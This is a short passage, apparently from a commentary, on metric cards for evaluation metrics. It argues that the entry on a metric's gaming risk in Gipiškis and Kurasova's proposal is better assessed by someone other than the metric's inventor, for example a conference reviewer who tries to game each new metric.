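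A card cannot show whether a particular company is exploiting a weakness, or list a weakness that nobody has found. Gipiškis and Kurasova suggest that a language model could draft the factual entries, but they leave the entry on gaming risk to the metric's inventor, who has the least incentive to look hard for ways to game it. It seems better to have someone else assess that risk, as Gipiškis and Kurasova did when they wrote their own example about another person's metric. Conferences that adopt the card could ask a reviewer to try to game each new metric and record the result.
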